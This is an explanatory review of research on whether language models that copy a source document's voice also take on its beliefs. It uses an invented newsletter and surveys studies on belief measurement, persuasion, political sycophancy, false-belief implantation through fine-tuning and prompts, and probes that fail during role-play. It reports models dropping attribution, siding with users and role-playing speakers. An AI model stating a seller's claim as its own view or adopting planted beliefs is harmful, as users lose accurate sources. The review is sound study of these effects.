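# Whether adopting a source document's voice makes language models adopt its beliefs

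## What does it mean for a model to take on a document's voice or its beliefs?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people routinely give them documents to summarise, compare or act on. The model's reply often echoes a document's wording, so it tends to be stiff after a contract and chatty after a casual blog post. Echoing a document's wording is different from adopting its opinions, but the two are easy to confuse because most real documents combine a manner of speaking with a set of beliefs.

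### One newsletter, four summaries

In this invented example, a wellness company sends its customers a newsletter about a sleep powder called Noctavine. It reads: "Our community is sleeping deeper than ever! After four weeks with Noctavine, 31 of 40 members told us their nights had changed. Your body remembers how to rest. Noctavine simply reminds it." The evidence is weak. The company surveyed its own customers and had no placebo group, so nobody can tell how many of the 31 would have slept better anyway. A user pastes the newsletter into a chat and asks for a short summary. Here are four replies a model might give.

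| | Neutral prose | The newsletter's tone |
|---|---|---|
| **Names the company as source** | "The company says Noctavine improves sleep. It cites a survey in which 31 of 40 customers reported better nights." | "Restless nights? The makers of Noctavine promise a gentle return to deep sleep, and they say 31 of 40 members have already felt it." |
| **States the claim as fact** | "Noctavine improves sleep. In a four-week study, 31 of 40 users had better nights." | "Say goodbye to restless nights! Noctavine gently brings back the deep sleep your body remembers, as 31 of 40 users found." |

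Moving across the table changes the register, the style of language tied to a setting. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) follows the linguists Douglas Biber and Susan Conrad in tracing registers to the situation in which language is used: its purpose, its audience, and whether people are speaking or writing. Voice means the register together with the speaker it implies, who here is a warm friend selling powder.

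The rows of the table differ in who vouches for the claim. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, and endorsing it means asserting it as one's own instead of reporting that someone else makes it. The newsletter contains at least two claims, that Noctavine improves sleep and that 31 customers said so, and the second can be true while the first is false. The neutral summary in the bottom row merges them by replacing "told us" with "had better nights", which states the customers' report as fact.

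Stance, the attitude a text expresses for or against something, is independent of both distinctions. The cheerful summary that names the makers asserts nothing of its own about sleep, but its word "gentle" favors the company. A reply such as "Noctavine works, but it costs too much" accepts the claim but criticizes the product.

Credulity is a readiness to accept claims without enough support, and a single summary can't establish that a model has it. The flat statement "Noctavine improves sleep" may be a sign of it. Stronger evidence would be that reading the newsletter also made the model easier to convince about another firm's joint cream. A cheerful tone is poor evidence for or against credulity. The flat version is arguably the most misleading of the four, because its tone gives readers no reason to doubt it.

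### Why models match what came before

The newsletter forms part of the model's context, which is all the text available to it when it answers, including instructions, documents and its own earlier replies. In-context learning occurs when this text changes the model's behaviour without changing its weights, the numbers set during training. Researchers often use the term only for learning from worked examples, such as a few English words with their French translations, followed by a word to translate. In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) argue for a much wider use that covers any case where earlier text helps to predict later text, including instructions and hints about who is speaking. In one of their examples, a prompt that introduced the answer as the work of a "masterful French translator" produced better translations than simple worked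 examples did.

Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's weights. Training a model this way on a thousand wellness newsletters would alter it for every later conversation, whereas a newsletter in one conversation's context can affect only that conversation.

Models tend to match a document because of how developers train them. In the first stage, pre-training, a model learns to continue a vast number of human documents. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that doing this well requires modelling the writer's goals, style and temperament. The forum post *LLMs roleplay characters* gives the example of a moisturiser review that breaks off in mid-sentence. Predicting the rest requires a picture of the reviewer, and it would be a bad prediction for her to switch suddenly to the language of a clinical trial or lose faith in the cream. The clues that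 she is chatty also suggest that she is satisfied, so a good continuation of her text would probably include both her voice and her belief.

Developers then fine-tune the model to reply as a helpful character, which Marks and colleagues call the Assistant. In their account, this training selects and refines one of the many personas the model can already simulate, though they are unsure how complete that account is. If they are right, a request to summarise the newsletter gives the model evidence for two speakers, the Assistant and the company's copywriter.

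Stylistic matching is well documented in dialogue. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) had sixteen open models write one speaker's later turns in conversations from film scripts, radio interviews and a set of everyday dialogues. They scored similarity of length as 1 − |a − b|/(a + b), where a and b are the lengths of the reply and of the previous turn, so a 30-word answer to a 20-word remark scores 0.8. The models' replies scored significantly higher than a randomly chosen utterance in 81% of the pairings of model and dataset. In 62.5% they also scored higher than the original human reply. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions generally matched less than purely pre-trained ones, although they repeated more of the other speaker's proper nouns. The models were matching a conversation partner's last remark rather than a pasted document,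 and the experiment did not test what they took to be true.

Models are also limited in how well they can match a voice. Nieth and colleagues described a situation to seven instruction-tuned models, had them write in five registers, and counted 67 grammatical features in their writing. Every model's prose differed from human prose more than human samples differed from one another, and adding up to three human examples to the prompt usually reduced the difference only a little. A summary that copies the newsletter's exclamation marks and soft adjectives may still have a chatbot's grammar.

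### What "belief" can mean here

Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs at all. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that the models satisfy key conditions from several theories of internal representation. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that the models' words lack meaning because meaning requires intentions that models cannot plausibly have. We can study whether a model adopts a document's beliefs without settling this dispute. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses the term "quasi-beliefs" for belief-like patterns in behaviour, whether or not there is a real mind behind them.

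In the narrowest sense, a model's belief is its stated belief, the answer it gives when asked whether something is true. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, also requires the model's answers to be consistent across related questions. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts a broader idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as a believer lets an observer predict what it will do.

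Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, made that idea precise. They asked models sixteen differently framed questions about each of 500 cases in each of three domains, one of which was whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease. Some questions asked for a probability, some for a decision, and some for a bet at stated odds. They then checked whether one hidden number per case, read as a degree of belief, could predict answers left out of the calculation. It put those answers in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time for highly capable models, and much less often for weaker ones. By this standard, a model that writes "Noctavine improves sleep" believes it only if the rest of its behaviour fits, for example if it also gives the powder good odds of beating a placebo and recommends it to a tired friend.

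It also matters whose belief is in question. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) argues against attributing beliefs to a dialogue agent and allows only that a character it plays can appear to have them. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* adds that model beliefs depend on context far more than those of people or animals, and Smolin and Wilder found that they shift while a model reasons through a single problem. "The model believes Noctavine works" is therefore best read as a claim about this character in this conversation. Even if the belief disappeared once the newsletter was removed, it would still matter to a user who had acted on the answer.

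### Asserting, performing and reporting

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2021) defines asserting as claiming that something is the case. Novelists and ghostwriters write many declarative sentences without asserting them. In its published guidance for its Claude models, Anthropic calls an assertion sincere when it is a genuine first-person claim that something is true, and performative when both sides know it does not directly express the speaker's own views. Writing a persuasive essay on request and playing a role in a game are both performative.

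If the user had asked for a post in the company's voice, the gushing summary in the table would be ghostwriting and would reveal almost nothing about what the model accepts as true. A requested summary is harder to interpret. Anthropic's guidance allows Claude to explain what a tarot card means without adding that tarot has no predictive power, because the context makes the framework clear and the user can always ask. "Noctavine improves sleep" might likewise be shorthand for "according to the newsletter, Noctavine improves sleep," or it might be the model's own claim. The reader cannot tell which from the sentence alone, though a direct follow-up question ("Does it actually work?") would help. Some doubt would remain even then, because *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that models readily take the description of a situation as an instruction to play a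 part, even when nobody has asked them to.

Whether a chatbot can assert anything in the full sense is disputed. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) note that advanced chatbots defend, explain and retract what they say, much as people do. But they also take seriously the objections that chatbots may lack understanding, intentions, or any stake in their own credibility. They propose a borderline category, "proto-assertion", based on how the capacity to assert develops. For the newsletter, it is enough to look at behaviour and see whether the model stands by the sentence when challenged.

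Models distinguish asserting from reciting, at least when they judge other speakers. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, used sentences like "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", which sound absurd as sincere statements even though both halves could be true. They asked twelve models whether such a sentence made sense when a speaker asserted it, and again when she read the first half off a school worksheet and added the second as her own comment. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, the worksheet context raised acceptance by 53 percentage points on average, compared with 6 for an ordinary coherent sentence. The reasoning suggested that the models were recalling a known puzzle and applying its rule, with little thought about the speaker's state of mind. Judging someone else's speech is also easier than writing a summary, where the model has to keep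 its own voice separate from the source's as it writes.

Results from fine-tuning give some reason to doubt that attribution protects a model completely. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. They wrote each set of reactions from a single belief about the self, for instance that one is incapable. If the models had learned only a gloomy tone, all the negative beliefs should have risen together. Gloom explained part of the change, but the trained belief gained most in five cases out of six, and the models chose it 14 to 24 percentage points more often on kinds of question absent from the training. When Wu and colleagues presented the same sentences as the thoughts of another person, Sam, the shift in one model, Llama-3.1-8B, fell from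 22.0 points to 16.5, about three quarters of its original size. This training differs considerably from reading a newsletter, because it changed the model's weights and used hundreds of reactions that all expressed the same belief in their content as well as their tone.

### What is at stake in ordinary use

A research assistant's answer is harder to check against its sources than a summary of one newsletter. When asked what helps with sleep, the assistant may draw on twenty web pages, several of them from firms that sell powders, and combine them into one paragraph with an even tone. If it drops "the company says" (attribution drift), the user has no sign that the claim comes from a seller. Agents, systems in which a model carries out a task over many steps, add another difficulty because their notes become context for later steps. A note that reads "Noctavine improves sleep", without the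 company's name, can still be in context at the fortieth step, when the agent may be placing an order.

The remedy depends on what has gone wrong. Copied tone is mostly a nuisance, and an instruction to write plainly may fix it. Lost attribution requires checking each sentence against its source. Credulity would be harder to contain, since it could also affect how the model reads the other nineteen pages. If the newsletter's voice persuades the model, a firm could gain just by polishing its prose, and a developer could protect users by having every source rewritten in flat language before the model reads it. Rewriting would not make the model any less convinced if it is persuaded by the claims themselves.

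## How can a test separate the effect of voice from the effect of content?

Suppose a model reads the Noctavine newsletter, writes a gushing summary, and then tells the user that the powder works. This doesn't show that the tone caused the agreement, or the reverse. At least four explanations fit, and they make different predictions about what happens when a researcher changes the voice, the claims or the task separately.

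### Four explanations for the same reply

Adopting the newsletter's voice may itself cause the model to adopt its beliefs. After several sentences of warm, confident prose, the model may be more likely to write "yes, it works" than "the evidence is weak". If so, the model should agree less with a flat rewrite of the newsletter that keeps every claim. Asking for a cheerful summary should also raise agreement, even when the user just prefers that style.

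Alternatively, the model may infer an author and take both the voice and the belief from that author, as it would when continuing the half-finished moisturiser review. Voice then matters only as a clue to who is speaking, so other clues should work too. The byline "Noctavine marketing team" above flat prose should increase the model's agreement with the text, and a note that a sceptical sleep doctor wrote the cheerful text as a parody should cancel the effect of its cheerful voice. A model that has taken on a wellness copywriter's outlook should also judge magnesium sprays more favourably, even though the newsletter never mentions them.

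The arguments may also be what persuades the model, with style having little or no effect. In that case, a flat rewrite would not change the model's agreement, but deleting the customer survey would lower it and adding a placebo-controlled trial would raise it. Arguments do seem to have some effect. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), models argued legal cases before other models acting as judges. In all eight match-ups, an advocate given a summary of the arguments from the original case won more often than the same model without the summary, though the effect was small.

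Finally, the model may only be doing its task, and the reader may mistake this for agreement. If so, the apparent agreement should disappear when someone asks the model a direct follow-up question, and it should have little effect on later decisions, such as what the model recommends to a user with insomnia. Several of these causes could operate at once, so a useful test has to estimate how much each contributes.

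### Ways to measure a belief

A yes/no or multiple-choice question is easy to score, but the answer depends on the format. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models contested political questions, both as five-point multiple choice and as open questions. Among the seven models with publicly available weights, a model's answers in the two formats fell on the same side of an issue in only 70.6% of matched cases.

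Free text needs finer scoring than "agrees" or "disagrees". *When Generated Information Returns* (2026) records separately whether an article contains a false claim, whether it endorses the claim and whether it rejects it. A summary that omits the sleep claim and one that quotes it to dispute it would both score zero for endorsement, although a reader would learn very different things from them.

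Rating scales pick up small changes, including some unrelated to persuasion. In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) had four models rate policy statements from 1 to 7, thirty times per wording. Some rewrites kept the meaning and changed only the grammar, for example from active to passive. In Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, these rewrites typically moved the rating by 0.6 to 1.2 points, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 for repeating the same question and 2.1 to 2.3 for switching to a different issue. Putting a newsletter into another voice also changes its grammar, so a voice effect is interesting only if it is larger than the effect of rewording that keeps the meaning.

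A model's choices in a task can differ from its direct answers. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) fine-tuned eight models on falsehoods such as "The capital of France is Berlin". Asked directly, the models preferred the false capital 95.8 to 100% of the time. They then had the models answer yes/no questions in a guessing game, where a fixed rule used the answers to pick one of eight city cards. Training on falsehoods raised picks of the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points compared with training on true statements. Part of the gap may be due to the game's difficulty, since the rule picks the false capital only when several answers point to it.

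A model can give the same answer in two conditions but hold it more firmly in one. Someone with no prior view of a coin who has seen *k* heads in *n* tosses should put the chance of another head at (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). One head in two tosses and twenty in forty both give 50%, but one more head should raise the first estimate to 60% and the second only to about 51%. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, used this idea to estimate how many new tosses a model's belief is worth. They showed nine models 64 tosses, either written out in order or summarised as a count. An ideal reasoner would treat both as worth 64, but the written-out tosses were worth 20 to 53 and the count 9 to 151, depending on the model. A voice experiment could use this method by telling the model about a failed trial of Noctavine and comparing how much its belief changes after each version of the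 newsletter.

Probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activity, do not depend on what the model writes, but a signal they detect in one setting can be missing in another. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) trained probes to tell valid statistics from impossible ones in two models. When a claim stood alone, the probes averaged 0.87 and 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. When it appeared among four conflicting sources, the averages fell to 0.52 and 0.56. The readings of truth probes can even reverse during role-play, which is a problem if the model may be playing the newsletter's author.

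### Belief depth

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) combined several measures into a test of "belief depth", the degree to which a new belief behaves like knowledge from pre-training. They gave Llama 3.3 70B one false fact at a time, from a set of 24 that included the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. In one condition, they fine-tuned the model on 40,000 synthetic documents consistent with the false fact. In another, they put the fact in a persuasive system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a context. The prompt is more like reading a newsletter than the fine-tuning is.

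Slocum and colleagues tested for generality, robustness and internal representation. Generality means that the model uses the fact where nobody has mentioned it, for instance when writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Robustness means that the model keeps the belief when told to answer from first principles, when asked to criticise a text that contains it, and through a four-turn debate with another model. They tested internal representation by checking whether truth probes classed the false statement as true and the correct one as false.

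Prompted beliefs generalized well and passed the standard probes, except when the falsehood was blatant, but models often abandoned them when challenged. Fine-tuned beliefs mostly survived challenge, though some that contradicted basic science did not. Slocum and colleagues also trained a stricter probe on a mixture of implanted true and false facts, and it detected all but the most plausible fine-tuned falsehoods. They note that the probe might be detecting a quirk of the synthetic documents rather than disbelief.

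They conclude that prompting does not really change what a model believes. Requiring a belief to survive challenges may be too demanding a standard for documents. A person who trusts a newsletter at breakfast and changes their mind after a friend objects at lunch still believed it at breakfast. Robustness is therefore better for telling deep beliefs from shallow ones than for telling shallow beliefs from pretence. Generality can't rule out pretence, since a model playing along with its prompt would also set the oven to 450°F.

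### When first-person wording and stance part company

These measures all concern belief, but a test also needs to measure voice. In *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*, Liu and Ren (2026) scored first-person wording, one element of voice, separately from stance. They asked eight models from five companies 104 questions, on topics ranging from public policy to textbook facts. Each question came in five phrasings, including one that neutrally asked for the model's "take", one that asked what experts generally hold, and one that asked for the model's personal position.

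The wording score is the share of first-person phrases, such as "I think", among all phrases that attribute a view to the model or to someone else. For the stance score, two judge models sorted sentences into reports, the speaker's own positions, and filler. The score is the share of positions among the sentences on which both judges agreed, excluding filler.

Most models had wording scores near zero with the neutral phrasing, but stance scores of 0.27 to 0.48. They were taking positions without saying "I", so counting only first-person phrases would have missed it. But both scores rose in every model from the expert phrasing to the personal one, and the sizes of the two rises correlated at 0.95 across models. Even so, Gemini-3.1-Pro's wording score rose by 0.47 and its stance score by only 0.09, whereas Qwen3-Next-80B's rose by 0.44 and 0.23.

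The correlation does not show that first-person wording produces stance, because asking for a personal position encourages both. Liu and Ren also varied the request and gave the models no document to imitate. They sampled each answer once and did not check the judges against human labels. Their results support scoring voice and stance separately, but don't show whether the models accepted the positions they stated.

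### A two-by-two test

A factorial experiment can separate the two effects by varying voice and content independently and testing every combination. In an invented example, a model reads one of two equally warm versions of the Noctavine newsletter. One makes the disputed claims about sleep, and the other announces only a new jar and a change of delivery day. The model then writes a summary, either in neutral prose or in a voice that mirrors the newsletter. Afterwards the researcher asks the model whether Noctavine improves sleep and counts the answers that endorse the claim.

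| Answers endorsing the claim (invented figures) | No disputed claims | Disputed claims |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral voice** | 10% | 25% |
| **Mirrored voice** | 14% | 40% |

Mirroring adds 4 points without the claims (14 − 10) and 15 points with them (40 − 25). The 11-point difference between those effects is the interaction. The claims alone add 15 points (25 − 10), so if the two effects were additive, the bottom right cell would be 10 + 4 + 15 = 29%. A study that compared only the 10% and 40% cells could not show how much of the 30-point difference came from mirroring, the claims or their interaction.

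The size of an interaction depends on the scale used to measure it. Mirroring multiplies the odds of endorsement by about 1.5 without the claims and by 2 with them, so the interaction remains on the odds scale but looks smaller.

If only the arguments mattered, the two rows would match. The gap between them could arise because voice causes belief or because the model infers an author, and the researcher would have to vary the byline as well to tell which. The whole pattern could also arise without the model adopting the company's beliefs, if it treats "mirror this voice" as an instruction to speak for the company and keeps doing so in the follow-up question.

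### Controls

Asking the question in a fresh context helps with that last problem. In an empty context, the model should return to its usual answer. A more informative test keeps the newsletter and the finished summary but leaves out the instruction to mirror. If endorsement then fell from 40% to 25%, the instruction would be the likely source of the extra 15 points.

Models tend to favour their own writing, so another control replaces the model's own summary with one that a different model wrote in the same voice. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), each judge model ranked eight medical answers and placed its own an average of 1.22 positions higher than other judges did. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) suggests that a judge may favour an answer because the style is familiar or because the judge shares the opinion expressed. If mirroring had an effect only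 when the model wrote the summary itself, a preference for its own writing would be a plausible cause.

Asking each question repeatedly shows how much the answers vary by chance, and this design needs many repetitions. With 100 independent answers per cell, the standard error of the 11-point interaction is about 8 points, so chance could easily explain it. With 1,000 answers per cell, the standard error drops to about 2.5 points. Those answers should come from many newsletters about many products, because answers about Noctavine alone would be weak evidence about other products.

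A researcher could instead vary the voice of the newsletter itself, but then the rewrite must preserve its claims. *Style over Substance?* (2026), on bias in peer review by models, gives confident and cautious versions of the same sentence, but they make different claims. Papers in different styles "invariably" differ in quality in the first version and "tend" to in the second. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) reports that rewriting shortened its articles from 231 words to 139 on average and kept only about half of the named people, places and organisations. Reducing a document to its relevant sentences doesn't separate voice from content any better, and in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) such extracts shifted beliefs less than full reading did.

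A test that used only a warm voice might also miss an effect that a clinical voice would produce. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found that eight models gave more weight than people do to signals of credibility and less to emotional appeals.

### The closest experiments

No published experiment appears to use a full two-by-two design with a document's voice as one of the factors. The closest full two-by-two is in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), where Fu, Meng and colleagues studied models' tendency to side with their users. They showed thirteen models short news items, written to contain evidence for both political sides, and asked for commentary. The prompt also included a description of the user's political group, a first-person opinion, both or neither. Three judge models scored each reply from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

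The group description alone moved all thirteen models towards the views they associated with that group. Models can evidently infer opinions from who someone is, as the author explanation requires. Combining the two signals gave average shifts of 3.8 to 7.1 points across models, well below the 6.6 to 10.5 expected from adding the separate effects. The combined shift was smaller perhaps because a reply that already leans one way has less room to move. This is the opposite of the invented interaction above. The models most sensitive to group descriptions were generally the least sensitive to opinions, so a result from one model may not hold for another.

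Fu and colleagues varied facts about the user rather than the voice of a document, so their results may reflect sycophancy. Their opinion texts were also deliberately emotional, which mixed arguments with tone. The judges agreed less about replies to the combined signals, so those figures are less certain.

In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) measured tone and factual claims separately. They combined four summaries of statistical results with four instructions, from neutral to "brutally critical", and collected 30 reports for each of the 16 combinations. When an apparent effect had another explanation in the data, the harsh instruction changed the tone of 83% of reports and the factual conclusion of none. When the effect was real, it changed the tone of all the reports and the conclusion of 97%. Tone can therefore change without changing the conclusion, depending on the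 data. The harsh instruction also told the model to look only for flaws, so it changed how the model searched for evidence as well as its voice. The study used only one data summary of each kind, so the percentages may not hold for other datasets.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues came closer to changing words alone. They swapped politically loaded terms, such as "illegal immigrants" for "undocumented migrants", while keeping the policy question the same. The swap reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2% for three closed ones. Changing a question's premises had a larger average effect (1.14 points on a five-point scale) than swapping loaded terms (0.74 points). But loaded terms carry their own assumptions, and the test varied the wording of the user's question, not the model's voice.

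Pradhan and Goley varied how a source presented its claim. Six models read a workplace chat in which four sources gave conflicting estimates. One source either asserted its figure without support, gave a plausible account of its method, or gave the same account plus valid or impossible statistics. They measured the source's influence as (*y* − *c*)/(*a* − *c*), where *y* is the model's estimate, *a* is the source's figure and *c* is the average of the other sources' figures. The score is 0 if the model's estimate matches that average and 1 if it matches the source's figure. When the source stood alone against the rest, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.68 with valid statistics and 0.67 with impossible ones. Bare assertions had almost no influence on any model.

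The analytical presentation mattered more than whether the numbers were possible. But a description of a method is also content, and it gives a careful reader some reason to prefer the figure it accompanies. To isolate the effect of voice, a test would need two versions of the source that describe the same method, one in the language of a research report and one as a colleague might explain it in conversation.

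## Do models change their stated views after reading one-sided documents?

Many models change their answers to political questions after reading a one-sided text, in one case on more than a quarter of the questions. The most detailed evidence comes from *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (November 2025), by Jiayi Geng, Howard Chen, Ryan Liu and colleagues. They gave six models real political books and speeches, so voice, argument, author and subject all changed together between texts.

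### Fourteen texts and 51 questions

Geng and colleagues had a model answer a set of questions, carry out a task that filled its context with text, and then answer the same questions again. For the reading task, they used 51 policy questions, on topics such as gun control, rent control and a ban on TikTok. The model had to support or oppose each proposal and, in a separate measure, rate its agreement from 0 to 100.

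Seven of the texts leaned conservative and seven progressive. The conservative texts ranged from Machiavelli's *The Prince* to *Mandate for Leadership 2025*, and the progressive ones from the first volume of Marx's *Capital* to a 2010 speech by Bernie Sanders. The researchers capped each text at 80,000 words. They also asked the model to summarise the parts that "fully capture the spirit of the document", so its context held both the text and its own summary by the second round of questions. Writing on behalf of a view may itself change the model's answers, and this design can't separate that effect from the effect of reading.

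The researchers measured the models' actions by giving them small simulated jobs. In one, the model staffs a border checkpoint and approves or denies each traveller, and a second model, GPT-5-mini, judges which political position the choice reflects. When a model turned away a traveller with missing documents, GPT-5-mini counted this as support for stricter immigration controls, although an official with any political views might have done the same.

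| Share changed (%) | Answers, after reading | Answers, after research | Actions, after reading | Actions, after research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 27.2 | 10.8 | 23.3 | 24.7 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 18.4 | 10.6 | 17.8 | 14.9 |
| GPT-5 | 13.5 | 1.7 | 10.1 | 9.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0 | 9.5 | 25.6 | 23.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.2 | 10.1 | 9.1 | 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7 | 5.3 | 15.6 | 10.8 |

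Grok 4's 27.2% is about 14 of the 51 questions. GPT-5's figure may be too high, because its results for the fourteen separate texts average 10.4%. In the research condition, the models searched the web for material about the same works and wrote a report, and every model changed fewer answers than it did after reading the works themselves. Geng and colleagues point out that research agents mostly collect short excerpts and summaries, partly for copyright reasons, which leaves much less of the original text in the context.

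Conservative texts had more effect than progressive ones. Grok 4 changed 34% of its answers after the average conservative text and 20% after the average progressive one, and Claude 4 Sonnet changed 27% and 9%. The models gave fewer conservative answers to begin with, so more of their answers could change in that direction. GPT-5, for instance, took the conservative side on only 21.6% of the questions before it read anything.

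### How much would have changed anyway?

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tracked chatbots' political scores for several weeks and found that they changed from day to day, even though the questions stayed the same. For most models, these differences appeared within a day and grew little over the next 24 days.

Geng and colleagues had no condition in which a model answered the questions twice without reading anything, so they could not subtract random changes in its answers. They tested only whether the average share of changed answers was above zero. Because a share can't be negative, a model that changed a few answers at random could also pass this test.

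The research condition can roughly substitute for the missing control. After researching five of the fourteen works, GPT-5 changed none of its answers, so chance is a poor explanation for the 31.4% it changed after reading *Mandate for Leadership*. The results for the other models are less clear. If all the changes after research were noise, reading would have raised the share of changed answers by about 16 percentage points for Grok 4 and 8 for Claude 4 Sonnet, but by less than 4 for Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS. This assumption probably understates the effect of reading, since the research itself may have changed some answers.

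The actions look even noisier. Gemini changed between 23% and 33% of its actions after each of the fourteen texts, whichever way the text leaned, as would be expected if its choices simply vary from run to run. Grok 4, by contrast, changed 59% to 70% of its actions after four of the conservative texts and 10% to 23% after the progressive ones.

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) used the sort of control that the reading experiment lacks. Twelve models made yes/no judgments about computer code, forum comments and meals. Each model judged each item ten times in a clean conversation and ten times after a run of earlier verdicts that were mostly "yes" or mostly "no". The earlier verdicts shifted the new ones in the same direction by about five percentage points on average, and the effect was roughly twice as large on items where the model had given inconsistent answers in the clean conversation. The study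 used lists of verdicts rather than political books, so the five-point average does not estimate the effect of reading. But the larger effect on those items is a reason to be cautious about any measure that counts flips, because a small push can reverse an answer that was close to even.

### What in a book moves the answers?

Geng and colleagues tested four models on extracts of 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from four of the texts. For the two conservative texts, longer extracts generally produced more change. For the two progressive texts, if a change didn't come early, it usually didn't come at all. The researchers had deliberately chosen texts that had already produced visible shifts. Longer extracts also contain more arguments as well as more of the author's voice. More context doesn't always increase the effect, since five earlier verdicts had as much effect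 as fifty in Temkit's experiment.

Geng and colleagues also tested whether the passages about a given issue caused the shift. They scored each sentence by how close its meaning was to a survey topic, then blanked out the 10, 50, 100 or 200 closest sentences. On three conservative texts and ten topics, Grok 4 changed 90.0% of its answers after reading the full text and still changed 83.3 to 90.0% after reading the blanked versions. They conclude that the shift comes mainly from the broader framing that builds up over the whole text. Voice could be part of that framing.

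The evidence for this conclusion is weak. Three texts and ten topics make 30 cases, so 83.3% and 90.0% differ by only two answers. Two hundred sentences are also a small part of a long book, and the prompt still gave the title. In the reverse test, the model saw only the closest sentences, and Grok 4 changed 76.7% of its answers with ten sentences and 86.7 to 90.0% with 50 or more. For these texts, a few dozen sentences on the topic worked about as well as the whole book. The extracts were less effective in some other cases, but the result for these texts fits an explanation based on arguments just as well as one based on framing.

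Grok 4's ratings after reading Russell Kirk's *The Conservative Mind* are better evidence that something broader than argument changed its answers. They moved away from its original side by an average of 54.7 points out of 100. No rating could move more than 100 points, so at least 28 of the 51 must have moved. Kirk published the book in 1953, and the survey covers a TikTok ban, insurance for IVF and a national minimum wage of $12 an hour, so he can't have argued Grok out of its views on most of these issues. It seems more likely that Grok worked out what a conservative like Kirk would think, perhaps from the title as much as from the prose, and answered accordingly.

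After reading the progressive texts, Grok 4 changed 14 to 28% of its yes/no answers, but its average rating never moved by more than 1.2 points. The answers that flipped may have been near the middle to begin with, or some ratings may have crossed the midpoint while others became more extreme, so that the changes cancelled out in the average.

None of these experiments varied register. GPT-5's figure was 2.0% after Edmund Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France* and 31.4% after *Mandate for Leadership*, but the modern policy prose may not be the reason. *Mandate for Leadership* is a programme for a present-day American government and deals directly with several of the survey's subjects, whereas Burke was writing about France in 1790. Separating the effects of register and subject would require the two-by-two design described earlier.

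### Shorter texts, and irrelevant ones

A single argument in the prompt can change a model's answer. In *Echoes of Agreement*, Kaur (2025) had GPT-4 write one argument for and one against each of the 62 statements in the Political Compass Test, a political questionnaire. Four older models then rated the statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), ten times per condition, with and without an argument in the prompt. Mistral's average rating was −0.28 without an argument, 0.79 with supporting arguments, and −0.58 with opposing ones.

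The other models responded less consistently. DeepSeek-R1 shifted in response to opposing arguments but barely responded to supporting ones. Llama 3.2's score rose from −0.31 to 0.57 with supporting arguments and also rose, to 0.07, with opposing ones, which suggests that adding text has some effect in itself. Responses to some statements, such as one calling for penalties on businesses that mislead the public, hardly changed under any argument. Kaur also found that an argument's strength affected how often models moved toward it, as expected if content matters. However, the prompt asked for the "correct opinion", and a model might well take the only argument supplied as a hint about which opinion that was.

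In *Quantifying the Influence of Irrelevant Contexts on Political Opinions Produced by LLMs*, D'Avenia and Basile (2025) added text that contained no political argument. They used the same questionnaire but let the models answer in free text, and placed the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article before each question. Six of the articles were about musical genres, six were about household objects such as a sink or a chair, and six, for comparison, were about recent American presidents. The main model was a version of Llama 3.1 8B altered so that it rarely refuses to answer.

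Their controls for noise are much better than those in the book experiment. They switched off random sampling and combined ten wordings of the question with four instructions to take a clear position. They then compared each result with the result for the same wording and instruction without the paragraph. Some of the irrelevant paragraphs still shifted the political scores in a consistent direction.

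Some replies suggest that the model's stated views may shift because it role-plays a speaker based on the document's subject. After the paragraph on heavy metal, one reply began an opinion with "As a metalhead". After the paragraph on sinks, another explained that, as a sink, it had no personal beliefs about morality. The paragraphs themselves were all in the encyclopaedic register of Wikipedia and had no such speakers. If so, a document can change both the voice and the opinions of a reply without having that voice itself. But these are selected examples from a small model, and they don't show how much of the shift came from role-play.

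### Argument in conversation

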